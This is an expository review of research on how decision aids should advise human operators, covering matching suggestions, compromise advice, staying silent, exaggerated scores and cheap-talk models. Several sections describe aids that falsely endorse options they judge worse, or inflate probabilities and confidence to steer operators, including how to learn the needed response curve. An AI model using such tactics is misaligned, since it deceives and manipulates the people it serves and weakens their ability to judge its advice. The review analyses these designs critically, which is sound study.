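When the aid makes errors in predicting the operator's choice, it has to try to match that choice more often to maintain goodwill. At a threshold of 0.75, the aid could improve 40% of choices with a perfect predictor, compared with 33% at 80% accuracy. At 60% accuracy, attempts to match fail so often that they no longer raise belief at that threshold, so the rule is useless.

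Errors in estimating reliance often do less harm when the estimate does not have to cross a threshold. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, when the adherence level is fixed, the best suggestions change at only a limited number of its values, so a small estimation error often leaves them unchanged. The match-or-optimise rule is more sensitive to these errors because it turns an uncertain estimate into a yes or a no. A simple improvement would be to use the estimated probability that the operator will follow the suggestion as q in the comparison above.

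### The case for always suggesting the best option

An aid that always suggests the best option doesn't have to predict the operator's choice or estimate how much the operator relies on it, so errors in those predictions and estimates can't affect it. It can still be wrong about which option is best, but so can an aid that sometimes suggests the operator's predicted choice instead.

Its suggestions are also honest and easy to interpret, because each one means that, as far as the aid can tell, this option has the highest expected reward. Under the match-or-optimise rule, the operator cannot tell whether a suggestion of A means that A is better or that the operator seems unlikely to listen.

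This makes the advice less informative. Suppose the aid always correctly identifies the best option. If it always recommended that option, its agreement would show that the operator had chosen the best one. In the example with a threshold of 0.75, an aid using the rule agrees with the operator on 60% of trials, but on 22% of those it is endorsing an option it has identified as worse. Since agreement tends to make people more confident, the mistake may also become harder to correct.

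Matching also leads operators who judge the aid by its results to underestimate it. In the same example, the aid always identifies the best option but suggests it only 83% of the time. If results matter more to these operators than agreement, matching could reduce the reliance it is meant to build.

People can learn from clear results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. Some assistants argued for the correct answer every time, and others for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable assistants 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21% of the time.

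Reliance also tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This matters for the rule, because an operator who already relies on the aid doesn't need winning over. (The assistants argued their case in conversation, which persuaded people much more than a bare hint did, so an aid that only names an option may start from a lower level.)

Operators can also learn about the task from good suggestions. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) analyse an algorithm that chooses which medical tests a doctor sees. In one example, the doctor badly misreads the most informative of three tests, but would learn to read it correctly after using it once. For a single patient, the algorithm does best to leave that test out, with a prediction error of 0.09 compared with 0.25 if it includes all three. For three or more patients, it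 does better to include the test, because the doctor's more accurate readings later outweigh the early mistake.

More generally, Noti and colleagues prove that the more weight the algorithm gives to the future, the more informative the tests it should choose. That is the reverse of the argument for matching, where a long horizon is a reason to go along with the operator for now. Which argument applies depends on what the operator learns from a disagreement: something about the task, or only that the aid disagrees with them. (The doctor in this model always uses the tests the algorithm selects, so the algorithm never has to win reliance.)

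Finally, matching may work only on operators who don't know about it. An operator who knew that the aid sometimes agrees to gain influence would have good reason to give its agreement less weight. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, the seller gains from managing the honesty score only because buyers take it at face value and overlook the lies that nobody detected. Once buyers correct for those, managing the score earns nothing extra. A seller and a buyer have conflicting interests, unlike a well-designed aid and its operator, but the aid's gain from matching depends on a similar misreading. (Whether that makes matching deceptive is a separate question.)

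The counterargument is that good advice is useless if the operator ignores it, and operators often cannot learn how good it is. Even full feedback hardly helps in the gambles, and some jobs provide less feedback. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) considers someone who supervises a machine making high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. As Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe the model, the supervisor sees how good a recommendation was only after choosing to act. Even a rational supervisor may therefore never discover how good the machine is, and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

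Jones and colleagues also found that participants who never saw the correct answers followed consistently wrong assistants 48% of the time and consistently right ones 38% of the time. Without feedback, an always-best aid's record will not reliably persuade people to follow it, and an operator with a threshold of 0.75 could keep ignoring it for the whole session.

This reply justifies matching only after the designer has tried the alternatives. If the operator lacks feedback, the designer can show them how often the aid has been right in past cases. Doing so changed how much the workers in Lu and Yin's study relied on the model. If the aid is allowed to stay silent or suggest a compromise, the designer can try those too. Matching is worth trying if these alternatives fail, the operator's own responses show that agreeing with them makes them switch to the aid's suggestions more often later,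 and enough trials remain for the later gains to make up for the earlier losses. Otherwise the aid should suggest the best option, even if the operator will probably turn it down.

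## Compromise suggestions and staying silent

An aid can also suggest something between the best option and the operator's own choice, or make no suggestion at all. Neither is possible in the two gambles as described so far. The aid can suggest a compromise only if there is a third option or the situation changes from trial to trial, and it can stay silent only if the interface lets it skip a trial.

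### A weighted compromise

Azaria, Gal and colleagues, in *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, built an advisor for a driver who chooses among four roads to work every day. The driver wants a short trip, while the advisor's goal is to save fuel. The advisor knows each day's travel times and fuel use, and the driver does not. It suggests the road with the lowest value of

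(1 − w) × driver's cost + w × system's cost.

The driver's objective is to minimize travel time and the system's is to minimize fuel use, with each quantity divided by its average to make the two comparable. At w = 0 the advice is the best for the driver, and at w = 1 it is based only on fuel use.

On one day in the experiment, one road would have taken 43 minutes and used 3 litres of fuel, and another would have taken 18 minutes and used 4.19 litres. The four roads average 68 minutes and 5.6 litres. With w = 0.58, the slower road scores 0.58 and the faster road 0.55, so the advisor suggests the faster road even though it uses more fuel.

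Azaria and colleagues found w by simulation:

1. A simulated driver keeps a running cost for each road and another for following the advice. Past experience counts hyperbolically: a trip k days ago has a weight of 1/k, so yesterday counts twice as much as the day before and ten times as much as a trip ten days ago. If the driver did not try an option on a given day, a default value stands in for its cost.
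2. The driver chooses noisily. Each option gets a weight of exp(−λ × running cost), where a higher λ makes the driver more consistent, and the chance of taking a road is its share of the total weight. The suggested road also receives the weight for following the advice. If all five costs are equal, the driver takes the suggested road 40% of the time and each of the others 20%.
3. For every w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the program simulates 10,000 drivers for an average of 25 days each. It keeps the w that uses the least fuel.

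The search gave w = 0.58 with this driver, but 0.29 when Azaria and colleagues substituted one who usually picks whatever has worked best so far and occasionally picks at random. The weight therefore depends heavily on the model of the user. The researchers preferred the hyperbolic model because it best fitted 2,250 choices by 90 people, although a model with exponential discounting fitted almost as well.

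They then tested the advice on people who earned a bonus for short trips. They told participants that the advisor's goal differed from theirs.

| Advice | Fuel (litres) | Travel time (minutes) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 64.0 | – |
| Best for the driver (w = 0) | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| Compromise, w = 0.29 | 5.76 | 56.6 | 70.8% |
| Compromise, w = 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |
| Best for the system (w = 1) | 5.88 | 64.3 | 31.0% |

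Drivers accepted the advice most often at w = 0.29, but fuel savings were highest at w = 0.58. A designer who picked the advisor with the highest acceptance rate would have given up more than half of the possible saving. Advice that ignored the driver did poorly because drivers rarely took it. With four roads, a driver choosing at random would match the suggestion 25% of the time.

Which advisor is best also depends on whose reward counts. At w = 0.58, fuel use was 18% lower than with no advice, but drivers got to work no faster. At w = 0.29, they got there as fast as with the advice designed purely for them, and used 0.68 litres less. Someone who cares about both time and fuel could reasonably prefer 0.29. (The groups were small, with 123 participants for six kinds of advice, so the difference between 70.8% and 63.6% acceptance may be chance.)

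The conflict is plainer in a second experiment, in which Azaria and colleagues had 272 people set a car's climate control from 1 to 10, with a score that rewarded comfort and penalised energy use. The compromise advice lowered the average setting from 5.20 without advice to 3.95, while advice that always recommended the lowest setting lowered it only to 4.44. But the participants' own scores fell from 12.3 to 11.0, the lowest of any group. The formula includes the user's outcome only so that the user will keep listening, and it does not guarantee that the user gains.

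The compromise also did better than an advisor that planned ahead by solving a Markov decision process, which reached 4.36. Azaria and colleagues had to simplify the user model to make that problem solvable, and they suspect that the advisor relied too much on an inexact model. Another advantage of a fixed w is that the aid does not need to estimate the operator's current reliance.

In the two gambles, however, a fixed w produces no compromise. The risk-averse operator described earlier values a prize at its square root. Suppose the aid weighs expected points against that value, after dividing each by its average. It then suggests B on all 25 trials if w is above about 0.55, and A on all 25 if w is below that.

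### Weighing value by the chance of acceptance

A more direct approach is to estimate how likely the operator is to accept each option. Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015), in *When Suboptimal Rules*, give the expected gain from a suggestion as

chance of acceptance × (value of the suggestion − value of what the person would otherwise do).

This is why the aid in the earlier three-option example should suggest C, which the operator is more likely to accept, rather than B, the best option.

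Elmalech and colleagues then shorten the formula to the chance of acceptance times the value of the suggestion. This is a mistake because the value of the person's own choice affects the ranking. In the same example, the shortened formula gives 0.75 for A, which the operator is certain to accept, 0.08 for B (10% of 0.80) and 0.39 for C (50% of 0.78), so an aid that used it would suggest A.

For their experiment, they adjusted the advice by hand towards what they thought people would find intuitive, rather than using either formula. They tested it in two games, each with three groups of 50 people.

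In one game, the participant bids for a company worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely. The company is worth x times as much to the participant, and the owner sells if the bid exceeds the owner's value. On average, a company that sells is worth half the bid to its owner, and so x/2 times the bid to the participant. Every positive bid therefore loses money on average if x is below 2, so the best bid is 0, rising to 100 if x is above 2. People find this hard to believe, and only 3% of bids made without advice were optimal.

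At x = 1.6, the adjusted advice was to bid about 11. That loses 0.23 on average, but a bid of 60 loses 7.2, and 36% of unadvised participants bid 60 or more. The adjusted advice brought more bids within 10 of the best one:

| | Optimal advice | Adjusted advice |
|---|---|---|
| x below 2 | 35% | 40% |
| x above 2 | 43% | 64% |

In the other game, people estimated the probability that two students in a class share a birthday, and adjusted advice again brought them closer to the right answer. Elmalech and colleagues report that the differences among the three groups were statistically significant in both games, but they do not report a separate test comparing the two kinds of advice.

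When the two advisors in the company game gave identical advice, at x = 1 and x = 3, participants followed it more closely if it came from the advisor that had given adjusted advice in other rounds. This is the most interesting result for an aid that gives repeated advice. Elmalech and colleagues think those participants had come to trust that advisor more. Participants can't have been judging it by its results, because nobody saw any until the end. Giving more plausible advice seems to have made the advisor's later advice more persuasive, much as agreement did for Lu and Yin's workers when they had no feedback.

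The same approach may work less well when a person sees the outcome of each round. Levy and Sarne (2016), in *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction*, therefore designed two advisors for repeated use, one to raise users' profit and the other to raise their satisfaction. Each succeeded, and on the other measure did at least as well as optimal advice, no advice, or an advisor built for single decisions.

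*Modeling Assistant's Autonomy Constraints as a Means for Improving Autonomous Assistant-Agent Design* (Altshuler and Sarne, 2018) estimated people's responses from data instead of setting the adjustment by hand. The agent invests a person's money over 20 rounds rather than giving advice, and the person decides each round how much to hand over. The person sees the gain or loss but not which stock the agent bought. The amount handed over plays a similar role to adherence, because it determines how much the agent can influence the result.

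One agent always bought the stock with the highest expected return. Another added each stock's expected return to the predicted share of the person's money that the agent would get in the next round, then bought the stock with the highest total. To make that prediction, Altshuler and Sarne trained a model on data from 495 people whose agent had picked stocks at random.

In a comparison of the two agents with 679 other people and two sets of eight stocks, the agent that considered later funding received 64% of people's money in one set and 77% in the other. The agent that maximised expected return received 54% and 41%. Users of the first agent also made more profit. That agent started with safer stocks and moved towards riskier ones with higher returns as people gave it more control.

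Here, too, pursuing acceptance alone was a mistake. In preliminary trials, an agent that considered only its future funding kept buying the safest stock and earned little. Altshuler and Sarne acknowledge that their equal weighting of return and funding was arbitrary, so another weighting might do better. Their result also concerns trust lost through bad outcomes, not through disagreement.

### Why a well-meaning adviser panders

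In *Pandering to Persuade*, the economists Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study a related problem in which the decision maker knows that the adviser may be slanting the advice. The adviser knows the value of two projects, and the decision maker can accept the recommended one or take a fallback. Each project gives the same payoff to the adviser as to the decision maker, but the adviser gets nothing from the fallback.

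In their example, a risky project is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and a steady one is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. Suppose the fallback is worth 5.2 to the decision maker. If the adviser always recommended the better project, the decision maker would accept a recommendation of the risky one, knowing it was worth 7. But she would reject a recommendation of the steady one, which would be worth only 5 on average, and take the fallback. The adviser would then do better to recommend the risky project even when it was worth 1, because the adviser would get 1 from that project and nothing from the fallback.

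Honest advice therefore fails. Che and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that neither party can improve on alone. When the risky project is worth 1 and the steady one 4, the adviser recommends the risky one a third of the time. This is pandering, which means recommending the project that looks better when recommended, despite knowing that it is worse. Pandering makes a recommendation of the steady project more credible, because that project is now worth 5.2 on average when recommended. The decision maker accepts a quarter of the recommendations of the steady project and all recommendations of the risky one.

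Pandering lowers the decision maker's average payoff to 5.75, from the 6 they would get if they committed to accepting every recommendation and the adviser were honest. If the fallback is worth more than 5.5, no recommendation is persuasive.

The model covers a single decision, so the adviser gains nothing from being trusted later. The adviser panders because it maximises the chance of acceptance times the value of the project, which is the shortened formula of Elmalech and colleagues. An aid that also counts the operator's own choice at its true value has no incentive to pander. A designer creates that incentive by rewarding an aid only for accepted suggestions, even if the aid and the operator agree on how good every option is.

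Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested a similar game in a laboratory, with people as both experts and decision makers. Even when the experts earned the same from either action, they more often recommended the one the decision maker already favoured. Decision makers partly discounted those recommendations. This fits the earlier concern that operators who suspect matching will give the aid's agreement less weight.

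### Staying silent

In their work on learning adherence, Chen and colleagues let the aid defer, meaning it makes no suggestion and the person acts as usual. Each time the aid makes a suggestion, they subtract a penalty β from the reward. They prove that the best policy then makes a suggestion only when suggesting now, and advising as well as possible afterwards, gains at least β over making no further suggestions.

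For the operator in the gambles who chooses A on 60% of trials and has an adherence level of 50%, suggesting B without a record of the initial choice gains 0.015 points on average. If the interface has recorded that the operator picked A, the same suggestion gains 0.025 points on average. With β set at 0.02, the aid would therefore suggest B only if the interface recorded an initial choice of A.

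Few designers will know how many points to deduct for an interruption, so Chen and colleagues also let the designer limit the average number of suggestions per session. Their method learns good policies for every penalty or limit from one round of exploration. In their simulated video game with β at 0.3, a player who chased stars received advice almost only in the stretches with walls, and one who focused on avoiding walls received it almost only where there were stars to collect.

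Adherence is fixed in this model, so silence on one trial cannot make the next suggestion more persuasive, though it might with real people. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 online workers estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Each worker judged 50 cases and entered an estimate before any advice appeared. In one group, a model trained on earlier workers' estimates then showed an algorithm's risk score only if it predicted that the score would be closer to the truth than the worker's estimate.

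The accuracy measure below is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| When the worker saw the risk score | Accuracy of final estimates | Accepted when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| On some cases, at random | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the model predicted it would help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

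(The last row is a ceiling and not a usable aid, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance.)

Showing the score at random more than doubled the acceptance rate compared with always showing it, but the final estimates were no more accurate. Selective advice helped because of its timing. Workers adopted the algorithm's exact score in about 27% of all cases when the model selected when to show it, and in at most 31% when they always saw it. The total influence was therefore similar, but with selective advice more of it occurred in cases where it was useful.

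Noti and Chen also found what they call a scarcity effect. Among workers who saw the score at random, those who saw it less often were more likely to follow it. They caution that the experiment does not establish why acceptance was so much lower in the group that always saw it. If rarity makes people pay more attention, matching suggestions have a drawback that is missing from the reliance equations, because each one makes suggestions less rare.

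Silence also protected the workers' own judgement. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and workers who always saw its score almost never did either, although such estimates had been unusually accurate. Workers with selective advice gave a zero in 11% of cases, about as often as those with no advice. But if any estimate above 30% counts as a warning, false alarms fell from 38% with constant advice to 23% with selective advice, while missed violations rose from 42% to 51%. That could be a bad trade in a search for a missing person, where missing the person may be far worse than searching an area for nothing.

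The aid of Noti and Chen considers whether its advice would be better than the person's estimate, but not whether the person would accept it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, include both, along with the effort of dealing with a contradiction. Their program learns simple if-then rules that minimise

chance of acceptance × errors + α × contradictions,

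where α is the cost of one contradiction relative to one wrong decision. If α is 0.3 and the person would accept half of the time, contradicting them is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 60 percentage points. When α is 1, the program never contradicts anyone.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested it with simulated people on real data, including loan decisions. With α at zero, the error rates for the loans were:

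| Simulated person | No advice | Advice on every case | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice where their own judgement is weak | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Often does so, but not always | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Accepts advice where their own judgement is strong | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

Selective advice prevented serious harm when people used advice badly, with little loss when they used it well. These results assume that the program knows exactly which advice each person will accept. A real aid would have to learn this, and neither silence nor matching provides evidence about reliance.

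### Silence or a matching suggestion

When the operator has picked the worse option and seems unlikely to switch, the aid can endorse the choice or stay silent. Silence avoids false confirmation, which could make the operator more confident in the mistake, but it also loses any goodwill the endorsement would have earned.

The earlier example, in which the operator relies on the aid once belief reaches 0.75, gives an idea of the size of that loss. Heintzman and Williams do not model silence, so assume that a silent trial simply leaves out the agreement term. Assume also that the interface records the initial choice, that the aid always knows the best option, and that the operator picks it half of the time. The long-run results are:

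| What the aid does | Choices improved | Trials with a false endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Always suggests the best option | 0 | 0 |
| Speaks only to disagree | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees when the operator is right; otherwise corrects or stays silent | 30% | 0 |
| Follows the match-or-optimise rule | 40% | 10% |

An aid that speaks only to disagree does badly because it never voices its honest agreements. Belief settles at 0.40, compared with 0.70 for an aid that always suggests the best option. If the aid does voice its honest agreements, it builds enough trust to correct 60% of the operator's mistakes, and it can stay silent on the rest. This achieves three quarters of what the match-or-optimise rule does, without endorsing any option the aid knows to be worse. Even if agreement does build reliance, a designer should therefore try this approach before allowing false endorsements.

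If agreeing with the operator does not make them rely more on the aid, suggesting the best option is usually better than staying silent or falsely endorsing the operator's choice. Silence is better only if making a suggestion does some harm, such as interrupting urgent work or making the operator less attentive to the next suggestion.

Silence can also mislead. An operator who notices that the aid points out mistakes may take its silence as approval. If the aid also withholds suggestions that it predicts the operator will reject, the operator could become more confident in choices that the aid had assessed as mistakes. The interface should make clear that the absence of a suggestion does not imply approval.

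## Exaggerated recommendations and operators who notice them

A compromise moves the suggestion towards what the operator already favours, but an aid that recommends a number can also do the reverse and exaggerate. If a loan manager responds only weakly to the recommended figure, one that overshoots by the right amount will produce exactly the decision that the aid's designer wants. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) work out when this is possible and what happens once the operator, whom they call the judge, notices the exaggeration.

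### Full control

In their model, every quantity lies between 0 and 1. For a loan applicant, m is the ideal decision (here, the true probability of repayment), n is the aid's recommendation, and y is the operator's decision. The operator's decision is given by a response curve, y = g(n, x′), where x′ stands for the facts about the applicant that affect that decision. The aid uses those facts and others.

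The aid has full control of a case if some recommendation makes the final decision equal the ideal one, so that g(n, x′) = m. The curve only has to reach m, not cover the whole range from 0 to 1. A judge who considers only harsh sentences for murder is still controllable if the ideal sentence for murder is always harsh. But if a manager averages every recommendation with a gut feeling of 0.5, the decisions stay between 0.25 and 0.75, and no recommendation can produce 0.80.

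For their examples, Xu and Dean take a curve from psychological research on how people misjudge probabilities:

y = δn^γ / (δn^γ + (1 − n)^γ)

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability. The odds of the decision equal δ times the odds of the recommendation raised to the power γ. A higher δ means a more lenient operator, and a γ below 1 means the operator responds too weakly to changes in the odds.

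The loan manager has δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, so the manager acts on the square root of the odds the aid shows. If the aid shows the true repayment probability of 0.80, or odds of 4, the manager acts on odds of 2, a probability of 0.67, and lends too cautiously. For the manager to act on odds of 4, the aid must show odds of 16, a probability of 0.94. It then reports a 6% risk of default when it has calculated 20%.

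Xu and Dean prove that the aid always has full control with this curve, provided γ is above zero. Their definition also allows γ to be zero, in which case the operator ignores the recommendation. In practice, a low γ is a problem well before it reaches zero. At γ = 0.2, the aid must report a probability of 99.9% to get a decision of 0.80. If the screen shows whole percentages and stops at 99%, the decision cannot rise above 0.71.

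### Learning the response curve

The aid can estimate δ and γ from past decisions. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

log odds of decision = log δ + γ × log odds of recommendation

The data must include two cases that look the same to the operator but received different recommendations, because two points determine a line. If the manager left 0.50 unchanged for one applicant and changed 0.80 to 0.67 for a similar one, then δ is 1 and γ is 0.5. If leniency depends on several facts about the applicant, those facts must also vary enough for the aid to separate their effects.

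Truthful recommendations can provide this variation because the aid uses facts that the operator does not. Two applicants of the same age and income may have different credit histories, and therefore different truthful scores. The aid can therefore learn how to exaggerate from a period when all its recommendations were truthful.

With real data, two cases are far too few because decisions are noisy. Honest scores may seldom be as high as 0.94, in which case the predicted response to that score comes from the formula rather than from the manager's past decisions. And if the manager interviews applicants, those with high scores probably also make better impressions. The fitted line would then attribute some of the interview's influence to the score, and the aid would overestimate the effect of changing the score alone.

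### Exaggeration tested on people

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried a similar method on people. Participants were asked questions such as which of two cities a photo showed, and answered by placing a pointer on a scale from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. They then saw advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer. They knew the advice was right about 80% of the time, but received no feedback on individual questions.

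In the first round of data, participants changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model to these responses and used it to decide how far to inflate the confidence of the advice, without changing which answer it favoured. The inflated advice improved people's final answers across four tasks. The researchers accept that it can mislead users and say the method is not yet suitable for practical use.

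Inflated confidence does not always help. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) also asked people to identify cities, with help from a program that was right 70% of the time. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its stated confidence averaged 70%, but by only 7.2 points when its stated confidence averaged 80%. The researchers had not fitted this inflation to how the participants responded, which may explain the different result.

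Only 26% of the people with the overconfident program recognised the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about it and gave them feedback during a practice phase. Recognition rose to 74%, but participants also trusted the program's answers less, although these were as accurate as before. They rejected too much good advice, and their results were no better overall. If operators find out that an aid exaggerates, it may therefore lose more than its extra influence, because they may also discount its sound advice.

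### Each side corrects for the other

The people in that experiment could distrust the program but could not work out how it had arrived at its figures. Xu and Dean next consider an operator who can. They also change the source of the disagreement. This operator reads probabilities correctly (γ = 1) but knowingly wants a higher decision than the aid's designer does, like a loan officer who believes women should get more loans.

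The designer and the operator take turns adjusting, each assuming the other won't change. Suppose the operator wants odds twice as high as the designer does (δ = 2), and the applicant has a 50% chance of repaying.

| Round | What changes | Recommendation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aid is truthful; operator doubles the odds | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Aid halves the odds | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Operator multiplies the odds by 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
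| 4 | Aid divides the odds by 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Operator multiplies the odds by 8 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Aid divides the odds by 8 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 14 | Aid divides the odds by 128 | 0.008 | 0.50 |

By round 14, this applicant gets a score of 0.8%, and one with an 80% chance of repaying gets 3%. In the limit, the aid recommends 0 for everyone who is not certain to repay, and the operator treats any score above 0 as a 1.

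Xu and Dean describe the result as a loss of information and of control. Strictly, no information disappears in any finite round, since each score still corresponds to exactly one probability, and an operator who knew the rule could decode it. On a display that rounds to whole percentages, though, most of the differences between applicants would be gone. (Both sides also look only one round ahead, which is a strong assumption about an operator clever enough to invert the aid's rule.)

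### Why only an interval survives

If both sides choose their rules at the same time, exact scores cannot occur in equilibrium. The operator would decode them and choose the higher decision, and the aid would then do better by lowering its scores. Xu and Dean show that, where the two sides disagree, the aid in equilibrium reveals only an interval containing the ideal decision. The operator then picks the decision that is best on average over that interval.

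They adapt this result from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, the classic model of cheap talk, which is communication that costs nothing and commits nobody to anything. (The original proof contained errors. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, confirm the theorem and give a correct proof.)

Mark Dean (2017), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, works through a simple case. The aid's goal is a decision of m, the operator wants m + a, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants. All values of m from 0 to 1 are equally likely. On learning the interval, the operator chooses its midpoint plus a. At each boundary between intervals, the two neighbouring decisions must be equally good for the aid, or it would gain by misreporting cases near the boundary. Each interval must therefore be shorter than the one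 below it by 4a. With a = 0.05, the most informative equilibrium is:

| Ideal decision lies between | Operator decides |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.533 | 0.317 |
| 0.533 and 0.867 | 0.750 |
| 0.867 and 1 | 0.983 |

The lowest interval is the widest because low scores serve the purpose of an aid meant to hold the operator back, which makes them the least credible. Greater disagreement allows fewer intervals. At a = 0.1 there are at most two, and at a = 0.25 or above there is only one, so the recommendation conveys no information. There is also always an equilibrium in which the operator ignores the aid.

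Both sides lose by this. The typical (root-mean-square) distance between the decision and what each side wants, with a = 0.05, is:

| Arrangement | From the aid's goal | From the operator's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest scores, operator decides freely | 0.05 | 0 |
| Full control | 0 | 0.05 |
| Three intervals | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| No information | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Even the operator would do better under full control than in the best equilibrium. But the designer also does much better with honest scores than with intervals, and cheap talk arises only because the aid cannot guarantee honesty. Software can guarantee it more easily than a human adviser can, for example by letting outsiders inspect how it computes its scores. If the disagreement is small and operators are likely to notice exaggeration, the designer should prefer guaranteeing honesty to exaggerating scores that operators will then adjust.

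Most operators probably learn from experience how to treat the advice, which puts them between a fixed response curve and perfect strategic reasoning. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) compare what an adviser can gain from such a person with what it could gain by committing to a rule that the person understands. If the person's learning method ensures that no systematic change to their past responses would have helped much, the adviser can gain little more than it could with such a rule. But it can sometimes do significantly better against someone who favours whatever has worked best on average so far.

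### What the model takes for granted

Xu and Dean assume that the aid knows the ideal decision exactly, and they present their results as best-case limits. If the aid is fallible, full control passes all of its errors into the decision. Suppose the aid calculates 0.80 for an applicant whose true probability is 0.60. An honest score would lead the manager to 0.67, so the manager's excessive caution would remove about two thirds of the error. An exaggerated score would lead the manager to 0.80, leaving the full error in place.

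They also assume that the operator knows nothing that the aid doesn't, which is the hardest assumption to accept. If the manager has heard that the applicant is about to lose a job, a decision of 0.67 may be better than 0.80, and an aid that moves the decision back to 0.80 discards the manager's only contribution. Xu and Dean suggest asking operators for their private information, or separating it from their biases, which they expect to be difficult. Recording an operator's initial choice is a crude way to ask for that information.

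The third assumption, that the two sides want different things, applies only to the games. The manager with γ = 0.5 may want what the designer wants and only misread probabilities. Such a manager might welcome the exaggeration on discovering it, but the exaggeration works only while the misreading lasts. A manager who learns to take scores at face value will treat a 20% risk of default as 6%. Xu and Dean's worked game fixes γ at 1, so it doesn't cover this case.

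### From numbers to options

The condition for full control also applies to a choice between options. In the two gambles, the aid controls a trial only if some suggestion would lead the operator to choose B. No suggestion will if the operator has settled on A and ignores the aid. If an operator would pick A on 60% of trials without the aid and has an adherence level of 50%, suggestions can move the probability of B anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7, but they cannot make B certain.

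Exaggeration does not carry over to suggestions such as "choose B", because they have no stronger version. The aid could exaggerate only a number shown beside the suggestion, such as its confidence in that suggestion.

A designer also cannot learn how an operator responds to the aid from truthful recommendations alone. An aid that always recommends the best option suggests B on all 25 trials of a game, so its recommendations never vary. Unless the interface records the operator's initial choices, the designer cannot tell whether the operator follows the aid or would have chosen B anyway.

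In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) study repeated choices directly. In one of their examples, a marketplace warns a merchant about possible fraud, and the merchant either ships the order or checks it first. The merchant underreacts, moving only a fraction α of the way from their initial estimate of the fraud risk to the estimate the warning justifies. Suppose 25% of orders are fraudulent, the merchant checks an order when fraud seems at least 60% likely, and α is 0.7. To prompt a check, the warning must imply a 75% chance of fraud, since 0.25 + 0.35/0.7 = 0.75. If α is below 0.47, even a warning that implied certain fraud would not change the merchant's decision.

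The marketplace strengthens its warnings by issuing fewer false alarms, not by overstating the risk. It does not know α and sees only what the merchant does. Pan and colleagues show that it should usually start with warnings that are stronger than necessary and weaken them in small steps, because a warning slightly too strong adds little loss, while one slightly too weak has no effect. The marketplace's total extra loss, compared with one that knew α, then grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The result requires α to stay fixed and the marketplace to commit publicly to its rule in every round, so it does not cover an agreement effect or deception.

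### Advisers with a reputation

Xu and Dean's model treats each case separately, but an aid that advises the same operator repeatedly acquires a reputation. In the classic treatment, *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), a person who is unsure of an adviser's motives can judge them only by what the adviser does, so an adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations, the adviser then benefits from using that credibility to mislead the person.

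Sobel took it for granted that a well-meaning adviser tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that even an adviser who shares the decision maker's goals may lie in order to keep influence for later. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the adviser's information is correct 80% of the time. The decision maker thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is biased and always reports 1. If an unbiased adviser reports truthfully, the probability that this adviser is unbiased changes as follows:

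| Report | Probability that the adviser is unbiased |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1, which proves correct | 44% |
| 1, which proves wrong | 17% |

Reporting 1 damages the adviser's reputation even when 1 is correct. An unbiased adviser therefore has a reason to report 0 when the evidence points to 1, and if later decisions matter enough, the first report conveys no information.

This is close to the case for matching suggestions, and it gives a rational operator a reason to show something like an agreement effect. An operator who favours A and suspects the aid of pushing B should trust it more after it suggests A, because the aid has gone against its suspected bias and not because it agrees with the operator. If the operator favours B and has the same suspicion, a suggestion of B should lower trust even though the two agree. Neither the reliance equations nor the experiments on agreement separate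 the effect of agreement from the effect of going against a suspected bias.

An adviser may instead care about looking well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) find that such an expert can convey at most two messages, roughly the direction of the evidence but not its strength. When everyone already thinks one answer is very likely, the expert leans towards it and conveys nothing. If designers reward an aid for seeming competent, it could therefore agree with operators in the cases where a warning would be most surprising. In *Too good to be truthful* (Schottmüller, 2016), an adviser who comes to seem more competent is more tempted to push a private agenda.

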